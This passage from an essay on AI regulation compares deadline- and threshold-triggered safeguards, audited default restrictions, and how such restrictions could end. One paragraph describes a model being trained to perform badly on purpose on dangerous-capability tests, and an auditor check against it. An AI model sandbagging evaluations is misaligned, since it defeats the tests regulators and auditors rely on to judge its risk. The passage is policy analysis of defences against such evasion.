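| What happens | Safeguard ready with a date only | With a threshold only | With whichever comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in month 2, danger in month 11 | Month 12, too late | Month 7, in time | Month 7, in time |
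| Tests miss the warning, danger in month 18 | Month 12, in time | Not in time | Month 12, in time |
| Warning in month 40, danger in month 49 | Month 12, very early | Month 45, in time | Month 12, very early |

The combined rule is the only one that is never late, but in the last row the company has to put the safeguard in place almost three years before it is needed. That may be acceptable for better security against theft, which is worth having anyway, but it would not be for a ban on training.

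For restrictions, the date could apply to the test result instead. By a fixed day, and at regular intervals afterwards, an outside auditor would have to confirm that a company's models were below the threshold. Without that confirmation, the restriction would start automatically, as under the American hazardous-waste law. If progress were slow, the company would get its confirmation and carry on. If the tests were inconclusive, as Anthropic's biology tests were, the restriction would apply until better tests existed, which would give the company a reason to pay for them. Under most current policies, a company benefits from ambiguous results because it can keep going.

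This design does not help if a test wrongly clears a dangerous model, which could happen if a company trains its model to do badly on purpose. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks and checking whether its scores jump. An auditor could also rush as the date approaches, as FDA reviewers may have done with drugs. That is less likely if the restriction stays in place until the auditor finishes. The company would then press for a quick answer, so it should not be able to choose or dismiss the auditor.

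The default consequence of a missed deadline also has to be mild enough for a government to let it happen. Congress twice postponed its car standards instead of closing the industry, and few governments would shut down a leading AI company because an audit was late. They might accept a rule that lets the company keep selling its current models but not train or use a stronger one. A competitor abroad could still catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would take about a year if the leader stopped completely, and pressure to lift the restriction would grow over that year.

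The restriction needs a way to end. If it expired on a fixed date, the company could wait, as a government that dislikes a treaty's limits can. If it ended when the auditor confirmed that the safeguards worked, the company would have a reason to finish them. The smallpox collections show the risk of letting an interested party judge when a condition is met, because the scientists who wanted to keep the virus had the most say over when their research was complete.
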